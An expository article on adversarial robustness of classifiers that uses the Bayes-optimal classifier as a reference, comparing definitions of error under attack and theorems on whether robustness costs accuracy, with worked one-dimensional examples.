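# The Bayes-optimal classifier as the reference point for adversarial robustness

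## The Bayes classifier and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. The Bayes classifier for a given problem assigns every input its most probable label, and no other classifier makes fewer mistakes on average. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Judging whether an answer on a changed input is correct requires a standard, and much of the theory uses the Bayes classifier as that standard.

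### The best possible rule

Suppose that inputs and labels arrive in random pairs (X, Y), and that some joint distribution fixes how often each pairing turns up. For any particular input x, the distribution then also fixes a probability for each label k:

p(k | x) = P(Y = k | X = x)

The conditional class probability is the probability of a label given the input. For a sharp photograph of a dog, one label has a probability close to 1. Other inputs are ambiguous. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of such pictures showed cats and 30% showed dogs, a classifier given only the picture could label at most 70% of them correctly.

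The Bayes classifier picks the label with the largest conditional class probability, the Bayes label of x. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average of whatever probability is left over:

Bayes error = E[ 1 − max over k of p(k | X) ]

*The Bayes Classifier* (Davenport and Romberg, 2017) proves with a few integrals that no rule has a lower error rate than the Bayes classifier, but the main idea can be explained without them. At any input x, a rule f is right with probability p(f(x) | x). This is one of the conditional class probabilities at x, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the probability that the Bayes classifier is right at x. Since this holds at every input, it holds on average over all inputs, so f cannot be right more often than the Bayes classifier.

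With two labels, choosing the other label over the Bayes label at x raises the probability of error there by the difference between the two conditional class probabilities. The increase is 90 percentage points where the probabilities are 95% and 5%, but only 2 points where they are 51% and 49%. At an exact tie, both labels have the same probability of error, so one distribution can have several Bayes classifiers.

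Here is an example small enough to work by hand. The input is a single number. There are two equally likely classes, labelled −1 and +1. Inputs of class −1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and inputs of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1. Bayes' theorem gives

p(+1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

which is 50% at x = 0, about 65% at x = 0.3 and about 88% at x = 1. The Bayes classifier therefore cuts the line at 0 and answers +1 to the right of the cut and −1 to the left. It errs on an input of class +1 when that input falls below 0, one standard deviation under its mean. The probability of that is Φ(−1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, or about 15.9%. Class −1 is the mirror image, so the Bayes error is 15.9% too. A rule that cuts at 0.5 instead has an error rate of 18.8%.

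That 15.9% arises because the two bell curves overlap, and an input from the overlap could have come from either class. Poor training and too little data don't contribute to it.

Outside such toy problems, nobody knows the distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls this position "pretty desperate" because one can write down the optimal rule but cannot compute it or the Bayes error. Davenport and Romberg describe the k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels an input by a majority vote of the k closest training examples. As the training set grows, the method's error rate converges to the Bayes error for any distribution, provided that k also grows but more slowly than the training set. They add that convergence may be very slow.

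### Small changes that fool a model

The error rates so far, which we call standard error, are averages over inputs as they naturally occur. A model with a low standard error can still be easy to fool. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that were hard to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, Battista Biggio and others had independently shown around the same time that an attacker could evade older kinds of classifier in the same way.

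Random noise reduces accuracy much less than optimised changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hard for a person to read, yet the model got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

"Small" needs a number, and the usual way to get one is to take a norm of the difference z between the altered input and the original. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) lists the common choices:

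- L0 counts the coordinates that differ. For an image this is the number of altered pixels, however large each alteration is.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ zᵢ²).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |zᵢ|. An attacker under an L∞ limit may touch every pixel, but none by more than the limit.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 under all of these norms, while brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 under L∞, 2.8 under L2 and 784 under L0. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that no distance metric perfectly measures perceptual similarity. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) observes that L∞ has become the predominant choice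 for images. In the running example, where inputs lie on a line, L2 and L∞ both equal the distance moved.

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make in the chosen norm. Papers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, often use an L∞ radius of 8/255, which means 8 steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. Once the norm and the radius are fixed, the robust error of a classifier f is

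robust error = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ Y )

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. An input counts toward the robust error if the classifier already misclassifies it, or if some allowed change to the input would cause a misclassification. At ε = 0, only inputs that are already misclassified count, so the robust error equals the standard error.

In the running example, let ε = 0.5. An input of class +1 counts as an error whenever it lies below 0.5, because the attacker can push it across the cut. The robust error of the Bayes classifier is then Φ(−0.5), about 30.9%. Inputs it misclassifies even without an attack account for 15.9 percentage points, and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie within 0.5 of the cut account for the other 15.0.

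### Training, attacking and certifying

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min–max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, Y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change to the input, and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the trainer replaces each training input with the worst altered version it can find and updates the model on it. Networks trained this way correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images and more than 89% of handwritten digits under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

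They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to find those altered versions. The attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the resulting image is outside the allowed radius, the attack moves it back to the edge, and then it repeats the process. Fooling an undefended network takes few steps. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three for a standard ImageNet model, but some images on defended models can take thousands.

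A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded. Testing with attacks can therefore only overestimate robustness, sometimes by a large margin. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one cause. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predictions, and the measured robustness falls. Croce and Hein introduce AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without manual tuning: two improved versions of PGD, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy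 than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value.

Certification gives a lower bound on the same quantity. A certificate is a proof that no change within the radius can alter the model's prediction on a given input. Exact verification is infeasible for large networks (the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, as Brau and colleagues note), so practical methods use bounds. One family of methods limits how fast the model's score can change as the input moves. If the sign of the score s decides the label, and s changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no change smaller than |s|/L can flip the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have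 a certificate. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how loose bounds leave some robust inputs without a certificate, which lowers the reported figure.

Both errors are easy to reproduce in the one-dimensional example. With ε = 0.5, the true robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier is 69.1%. An attack that only moves inputs 0.5 to the right misses the class +1 inputs that would be misclassified if moved left, so it gives an estimate of 76.6%. For the certificate, take the log-odds as the score, which here is 2x. The score changes by exactly 2 per unit of x, and a verifier using that rate would certify every robust input. A verifier that could only establish an upper limit of 4 on the rate would certify only inputs at least 1 away from the cut, giving a certified accuracy of 50%.

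### The label of an altered input

Attacks, certificates and adversarial training all rely on the assumption that perturbing an input does not change its label. In the min–max formula, the input changes from X to X + δ while the label Y stays the same, and the robust error also keeps Y fixed. This seems reasonable for very small changes to photographs. Szegedy and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, writing that such changes "do not normally change the underlying class."

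The assumption fails on the line. If the attacker moves an input with the label +1 from 0.3 to −0.2, the conditional probability of +1 falls from 65% to 40%. The Bayes classifier then predicts −1, the more likely label there, and this counts towards its robust error. All 15.0 points that the attacker added above come from moves like this.

A robustness certificate guarantees only that a model's prediction is stable around an input, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong about an input and still hold a valid certificate that it will stay wrong nearby. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of prediction, and they know of no method that comes close to supplying it.

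The data distribution may not always determine the correct label for an altered input. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) define adversarial examples against a "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a person would label the input, and distinguish it from the Bayes classifier. They reason that the original distribution would never produce a photograph of a panda with computed noise added. The distribution therefore doesn't define conditional class probabilities for that image, although a person would still see a panda.

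## Three ways to define an error under attack

The robust error compares a classifier's answer on an altered input with the label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of error under attack in the literature by what they compare this answer with: the classifier's own prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, notes that researchers often confuse these definitions, which leads to claims that seem to contradict each other but don't.

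### The formulas

Let f be the classifier, c the function that gives each input its true label, and x′ an altered input. With the names that Diochnos and colleagues use, the risks at perturbation radius ε are:

| Definition | Risk |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ f(X) ) |
| Corrupted instance | P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ c(X) ) |
| Error region | P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ) |

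The error region is the set of inputs on which f and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push an input into it. In the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier sees only a corrupted copy of x and has to predict the label of the original x. The corrupted-instance risk is the same as the robust error, except that Diochnos and colleagues assume every input has a single true label, while the robust error uses whatever label Y came with the input. Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition, and Mądry and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition.

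Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball". The ball is the set of all inputs within ε of x. Under the constant version, f must output c(x) everywhere in the ball, while under the exact version it must match c at every point in the ball, including points where c differs from c(x).

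In the setting that Diochnos and colleagues studied, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Inputs are strings of random bits, and a rule answers "true" if every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists two bits, and the learned rule lists the same two plus 18 others. In a random string, about ten of those 20 bits are 0, so changing the learned rule's prediction takes about ten flips on average. Making the learned rule wrong takes about one flip on average, because the attacker only has to set the true rule's two bits to 1. The true answer is then "true", and the learned rule still answers "false". By the prediction-change definition, the learned rule is very robust, but mostly because its answer stays the same when the true answer changes. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces rules with too many bits in this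 way for many true rules.

### Scores in the running example

Labels on the line are random, so an altered input x′ has no single true label to use as c(x′). We use the Bayes label instead. The corrupted-instance column below keeps the actual label Y, so it is the robust error as before. The perturbation radius is 0.5.

The prediction-change risk of the Bayes classifier is the probability that an input lies within 0.5 of the cut, which is Φ(−0.5) − Φ(−1.5), or 24.2%. Its robust error is 30.9%. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) relate the two in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. An input counts toward the robust error if the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or if it lies in the classifier's "margin area", where some allowed change alters the prediction. Here 15.9% of inputs are wrong to begin with, 24.2% are in the margin area, and 9.2% are both. The error-region risk is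 0, because the Bayes classifier never disagrees with the Bayes label.

A classifier that outputs +1 for every input never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is 0. It misclassifies every input of class −1, so its robust error is 50%. Its error-region risk is 62.1%, the probability that an input lies below 0.5, because each such input either already has the Bayes label −1 or the attacker can move it to a point that does.

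| Classifier | Prediction change | Robust error | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (cut at 0) | 24.2% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Constant (always +1) | 0% | 50% | 62.1% |

Anyone choosing between these two by prediction changes would pick the constant classifier.

### Why a model's own predictions cannot be the standard

Zhang and Sun make the same point in an appendix. A classifier that always predicts one class is completely consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one over the number of classes, so they reject consistency alone as a definition of robustness.

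Ranking by prediction-change risk gives bad results for ordinary classifiers, not just the constant classifier. In the running example, inputs are densest at 0, where the Bayes classifier makes its cut, so the Bayes classifier has the highest prediction-change risk of all rules that cut the line once. Moving the cut from 0 to 3 lowers that risk from 24.2% to 3.0% but raises the standard error from 15.9% to 48.9%.

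No useful classifier can bring the figure to zero here. Suppose f never changes its prediction within 0.5 of any input. Inputs can occur anywhere on the line, so f gives the same answer at 0 and 0.5, at 0.5 and 1, and so on in both directions, which makes f constant. Zhang and Sun apply this reasoning to any connected set of inputs. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) states the local version, that a non-trivial classifier cannot be certifiably robust at radius ε at points within ε of its decision boundary. The argument doesn't apply if the classes lie more than 2ε apart, because a classifier can then switch its answer in the middle of the gap, more than ε from every input.

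The choice of definition also affects what a theorem about adversarial examples means. A 2018 result by Fawzi and others concerns how far an attacker has to move normally distributed inputs to change a classifier's prediction, but Diochnos and colleagues point out that a changed prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that results using the error-region definition cover only classifiers that already make some errors, because a perfect classifier has no error region to push inputs into.

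Using the label of the original input removes the worst of this problem but not all of it, since the constant classifier's mistakes now count as errors. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which answer according to whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. The true rule is therefore right on every input but still has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% against an attacker who can flip a single bit. In her thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Gourdeau adds that a constant rule has a risk of only 50% on the same problem if the bits are uniformly random.

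Parity is an extreme case, but the thesis proves a similar result for the "every listed bit is 1" rules. For example, the true rule might list two bits, and the attacker might be able to flip one. A quarter of all strings have 1s in both places, and one flip can change the true rule's answer to "false". Half have exactly one 1 there, and one flip can change the answer to "true". The true rule therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 75%, while a rule that always answers "false" has a risk of 25%. As the radius grows to cover the whole input space, a constant rule comes to have the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, but the true rule still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk.

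### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, trace the trouble to pairs of inputs that lie less than ε apart and have different true labels. A classifier that gets both right has to change its prediction between them, and the usual definitions penalise it for doing so. They propose judging each perturbation by a reference classifier g, which for images could be human vision. A change from x to x′ of size at most ε is an adversarial example for f relative to g if

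f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

That is, f agrees with g at x, and the perturbation changes f's label but not g's. If f already disagrees with g at x, Suggala and colleagues count this as a standard error, not an adversarial one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but it treats an input that the model already gets wrong as having an adversarial perturbation of size zero. Under both definitions, the reference classifier has no adversarial examples. When the Bayes classifier is the reference, Suggala and colleagues prove that robustness in their sense does not require giving up any standard accuracy.

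The constant classifier has no adversarial examples under this definition. To have one, it would have to agree with the reference at x and then give a different answer at x′, and it only has one answer. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, conclude that a complete picture needs the opposite fault as well. They call x′ an over-robust example if

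f(x) = g(x), g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = g(x)

Here the perturbation changes the reference label, but f's prediction stays the same. The rule that always answers +1 is over-robust on every input between 0 and 0.5, because its answer is correct for those inputs but the attacker can move them to where −1 is more likely. These inputs make up 12.1% of the total.

Gosch and colleagues needed the definition for graphs, where people cannot easily see whether adding or removing a few links has changed the right answer. They use the Bayes classifier as the reference on synthetic graphs because it shows whether another class has become more likely under the true distribution. Suggala and colleagues give a different reason for treating the reference as Bayes-optimal, which is that the training labels probably come from the reference itself, as when people both label the images and judge the perturbations.

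Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had already described the same fault in images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a labelling oracle O, which gives every input its true label, or a "garbage" label if the input belongs to no class. An invariance-based adversarial example is an x′ within ε of a correctly classified x such that f(x′) = f(x), while O(x′) differs from O(x) and is not garbage. If a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a meaningless scribble and the model still answers 3, the scribble does not count as an invariance-based adversarial example, because it has no correct digit.

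The limit on perturbation size also matters. An earlier definition by Jacobsen and others had no limit, but Tramèr and colleagues look only at a model's final answer, so an unlimited attack would be trivial. Given an image of an 8, the attacker could replace it with an image of another digit that the model misreads as an 8. Tramèr and colleagues used people as the oracle and tested the definition on handwritten digits.

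Adjusting the radius doesn't solve the problem. On the line, the input 0.3 is 0.3 away from the nearest inputs with the other Bayes label. A model that is robust within 0.3 of this input may still err at 0.7, where the Bayes label is the same. A model that is robust within 0.5 has to answer +1 at −0.2, where the Bayes label is −1. A better measure of distance would put every input with the same label closer than any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour rule that used it would make no mistakes.

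### One misplaced cut, both faults

Suppose a model has learned a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0. Its standard error is 16.9%, about one percentage point above the Bayes error. It differs from the Bayes classifier on the strip from 0 to 0.3, where it predicts −1 although +1 is more likely.

The model correctly assigns the Bayes label +1 to inputs between 0.3 and 0.8, but a push to the left of at most 0.5 can move them into the strip. Their Bayes label is still +1 there, but the model outputs −1. These inputs, 12.0% of the total, are open to adversarial examples. The model also correctly assigns the Bayes label −1 to inputs between −0.5 and 0. A push to the right can move them into the strip, where the Bayes label becomes +1 but the model still outputs −1. The model is over-robust on these inputs, which make up 12.1% of the total.

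Gosch and colleagues draw the same situation in two dimensions and point out that a test may reveal only one of the two kinds of error. If the data contained almost no inputs to the right of the strip, a search for adversarial examples would find almost none, and only the over-robust examples would show that the boundary was in the wrong place.

With two labels, the error-region risk covers both faults. If f and the reference disagree at x′, then either they already disagreed at x, or x′ is an adversarial example, or x′ is an over-robust example. The three shares don't overlap in these cases, so they add up:

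| Classifier | Disagrees with the Bayes label at x | Open to adversarial examples | Over-robust | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (cut at 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant (always +1) | 50.0% | 0% | 12.1% | 62.1% |
| Cut at 0.3 | 7.3% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 31.3% |

(The figures in the last row add up before rounding.) The misplaced cut makes little difference under the common definitions. The classifier that uses it has a robust error of 31.6%, against 30.9% for the Bayes classifier, and a prediction-change risk of 24.1%, slightly better than the Bayes classifier's 24.2%.

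The error-region risk has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to trivial disagreements with the Bayes label. Moving the cut from 0 to 0.001 makes almost no practical difference, but it raises the error-region risk from 0 to 24.2%, because every input within about 0.5 of the cut can now reach the thin strip where the model and the Bayes label disagree. In that strip, +1 has a probability of at most 50.05%, so −1 is almost as likely to be correct, yet the disagreement counts as much as one where +1 has a probability of 99%.

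Comparing probabilities instead of labels would soften the jump, because a model whose probabilities are slightly off would receive only a small penalty. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a robust error of this kind. The usual robust error rewards a model for giving the same answer throughout the ball, while the proposed one rewards it for matching the true conditional class probabilities at each altered input. For the move from 0.3 to −0.2 described earlier, the model should lower its probability for +1 from 65% to 40%.

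Chowdhury and Urner propose dropping the fixed radius. In their adaptive version, f must label x correctly and be constant on the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier is constant. This ball is large where the classes are far apart and small where they are close. However, the definition penalizes too little robustness but not too much. The constant classifier meets the second requirement everywhere, so its loss is just its standard error of 50%. The cut at 0.3 fails on every input to the right of 0.15, because the ball on which the Bayes label is constant then includes 0.3. Its loss is 56.3%, worse than the constant classifier's. The adaptive loss is therefore a less useful test of whether a model has nearly the right boundary than counting adversarial and over-robust examples at a fixed radius.

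### The case for the common definitions

The robust error is still the usual measure, mainly because it requires less information. Checking whether f makes an error near x takes only f and the label of x, which is already in the dataset. The error-region risk requires the true label of every x′ in the ball, which Liu, Gourdeau and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues all name as its drawback. The robust error also makes sense when labels are random, as on the line, without anyone having to decide what the true label of an altered input is.

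Natural data may not contain the missing labels. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input are always equal. The true label could be either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit all the data perfectly, so more data would not distinguish them, but they disagree once an attacker flips one of the two bits. Any classifier a learner chooses has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 50% under one of the two rules, although its standard error can be zero under both.

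The Bayes classifier is also undefined for points outside the data distribution, as Petersen and Zech's altered panda photograph illustrates. Chowdhury and Urner adopt the convention that such a point gets the label of the nearest region where the Bayes label is defined. This seems sensible for points just outside the data, but the distribution provides no evidence that it is correct.

The three definitions also agree under two conditions stated by Diochnos and colleagues. "Initial correctness" means that f is right on the original inputs, and "truth proximity" means that the true label doesn't change within the radius. When both hold, f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions need only truth proximity to agree.

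We can test these conditions on the line by narrowing the two bell curves. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the classes hardly overlap and few inputs lie within 0.5 of zero. A model that cuts at 0.3 then has a prediction-change risk of 7.9%, a robust error of 7.9% and an error-region risk of 8.2%, so the choice of definition hardly matters for this model. The choice still matters for the constant classifier, which scores 0%, 50% and 50.3% on the same three measures, because it is wrong on half of the inputs before any attack.

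A smaller radius also helps. In the original example, the share of inputs whose Bayes label can change is 24.2% at ε = 0.5, 4.8% at ε = 0.1 and 0.5% at ε = 0.01. Chowdhury and Urner call this share the margin rate. It measures how badly the data violate the margin condition, which requires that the Bayes label almost never changes within the radius. The margin rate falls to zero as the radius does, and Chowdhury and Urner prove that when it is small, the Bayes classifier's robust error is close to the lowest possible.

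As the radius ε shrinks, the attacker's contribution to the robust error on the line falls toward zero, from 15.0 percentage points at ε = 0.5 to 2.5 at 0.1 and 0.2 at 0.01. The Bayes error of 15.9% remains at any radius. With noisy labels and a small radius, the Bayes classifier's robust error and error-region risk therefore differ by little more than the Bayes error.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, since the classifiers people study are accurate and the perturbations small. Diochnos and colleagues similarly treat the common definitions as estimates of the error-region risk, because the label of x may be the best substitute available when nobody knows the true label of x′.

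The substitute works better for some datasets than for others. According to Gourdeau's thesis, the margin condition should generally hold for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are well separated. It is less safe to assume for handwritten digits, because some need only a small change to become an 8, and others could be read as either a 1 or a 7 even unaltered.

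## Theorems on whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to withstand attacks usually do worse on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a network with ordinary training classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under an L∞ attack of radius 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the drop. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training sets were small, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the sets grew.

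The loss of accuracy might still come from the training method, or it might be unavoidable. Theorems support both answers, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an error under attack.

### A distribution with a built-in conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

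With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicts the label only weakly, because its mean is 0.3 standard deviations from zero. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore has to use the weak features.

The theorem concerns an L∞ attacker with a radius of at least 2η, which is 0.6 here. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

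robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

In this formula, δ is an error rate, not a change to the input. With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. The theorem covers every classifier, including the Bayes classifier, so more data cannot help.

The proof needs only one attack, which leaves the first feature unchanged and moves every weak feature by 2η towards the other class, so that a mean of +η becomes −η. The weak features of an altered +1 input then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered −1 input.

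Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. The classifier's standard error is pA + (1 − p)B. An altered +1 input whose first feature is right looks like an unaltered −1 input whose first feature is wrong. The correct answer for the altered input is +1, which would be a mistake on the unaltered one, so the classifier succeeds on such altered inputs at rate B. Likewise, it succeeds at rate A on altered inputs whose first feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A, which is at most p/(1 − p) times its standard error when p is at least one half.

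The bound is tight. A rule that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, and an attacker with a radius below 1 cannot change that feature's sign. The rule therefore has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, which equals the bound at δ = 0.05.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training objective determines which rule a linear classifier learns. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d), minimising a standard loss produces a classifier with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial version of the loss produces the rule that uses only the first feature. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar conflict for networks that learn a classification task from examples supplied with the input. Unlimited data do not remove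 the conflict in that setting either.

### What the attack does to the Bayes label

The Bayes classifier for this distribution adds up the log-odds from each feature. A weak feature with value x contributes 2ηx to the log-odds of +1, so the hundred weak features of a +1 input contribute 18 on average. The first feature contributes only about 2.9 in either direction. The attack moves each weak feature by 0.6, which lowers the log-odds by 0.36 per feature and 36 in total.

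For a typical +1 input whose first feature matches its label, the attack changes the log-odds from about 21 to about −15. This takes the odds from over a billion to one in favour of +1 to over three million to one in favour of −1. The attack changes the Bayes label on 99.4% of inputs.

The Bayes classifier has an error rate of about 0.05% without the attack and an accuracy of about 0.6% under it, yet it gives every altered input the more probable label. The theorem is correct, but the "robust" classifier in its example uses only the first feature and so ignores most of the evidence. It keeps its original label when the Bayes label changes. Relative to the Bayes classifier, it is over-robust on about 94% of inputs.

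Someone who takes human judgement as the reference would still call the attack adversarial. Tsipras and colleagues expect people to be invariant to the perturbations used in robust training. Suppose the first feature is an animal's visible shape and the weak features are faint pixel patterns. A person who sees only the shape gives the same label before and after the attack, so a model that changes its answer looks fooled. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be why models beat people on some benchmarks.

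This defence involves a loss of accuracy. The person in the story is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs, a hundred times the Bayes error. A model cannot agree with both the person and the Bayes classifier, so one that agrees with the person makes the same errors. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for. The faint patterns are worthless as evidence if an attacker can alter them at will, however informative they are in natural data.

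### Splitting the robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two quantities that are supposed to conflict:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For the Bayes classifier on the line at ε = 0.5, the two terms are the 15.9 and 15.0 percentage points found earlier. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if reducing one term necessarily increases the other, and the identity doesn't establish this because it holds for every classifier.

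Zhang and colleagues give an example where this happens. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is cut into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate, starting with −1. No label is random, so the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. The last column below gives the error-region risk, which compares the prediction on an altered input with that input's true label.

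| Classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Constant (always +1) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The constant rule has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, and Zhang and colleagues note that no rule can get below 50%. The ranking is reversed under error-region risk because, as in the previous example, every successful attack on the Bayes classifier moves an input to a place where the true label is different.

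The decomposition led to a widely used training method called TRADES. Its objective has one term for errors on the original inputs and another that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and altered inputs. In the striped example, raising the weight on the second term moves the solution from the Bayes classifier to the constant one. Zhang and colleagues used TRADES to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. That success shows that the weighting is useful, but some of the output changes it penalises may still be correct.

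### No conflict when the Bayes classifier is the reference

Suggala and colleagues reply that the conflict comes from the definition. They judge each perturbation by a reference classifier g and call the share of inputs open to adversarial examples relative to g the adversarial risk. A training objective can then combine the two aims:

standard error + λ · adversarial risk

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. Their Theorem 1 states that if g is a Bayes classifier and the learner may choose any rule at all, every minimiser of this sum is a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ.

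The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard error, and its adversarial risk is zero because a reference classifier has no adversarial examples relative to itself. Leaving aside exact ties, any rule that differs from the Bayes label on a set of inputs with positive probability has a strictly higher standard error. Its adversarial risk cannot be negative, so the total of the two is also higher.

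A second part of the theorem replaces error counts with the logistic loss, a smooth loss that practical training can minimise. It requires the more likely label to have probability at least 50% plus a fixed margin at almost every input. The running example doesn't meet this requirement because the probability of +1 passes smoothly through 50% at x = 0.

Theorem 1 proves less than "there is no trade-off" suggests. Its definition never penalises agreement with the Bayes classifier, so the Bayes classifier has zero adversarial risk on any distribution and at any radius. This holds even for the stripes, where a small step from any input can change the classifier's prediction. The constant classifier also has zero adversarial risk, and only the standard-error term rules it out. Setting λ to zero gives the same minimisers on the data, so the theorem doesn't show how stable an accurate classifier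 can be.

The new definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness because its reference classifier g is Bayes-optimal. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that with any other reference the two terms favor different classifiers, so a small λ gives a rule close to the Bayes classifier and a large λ gives one close to the reference. For instance, if g is the person who sees only the first feature in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict returns under the new definition as well.

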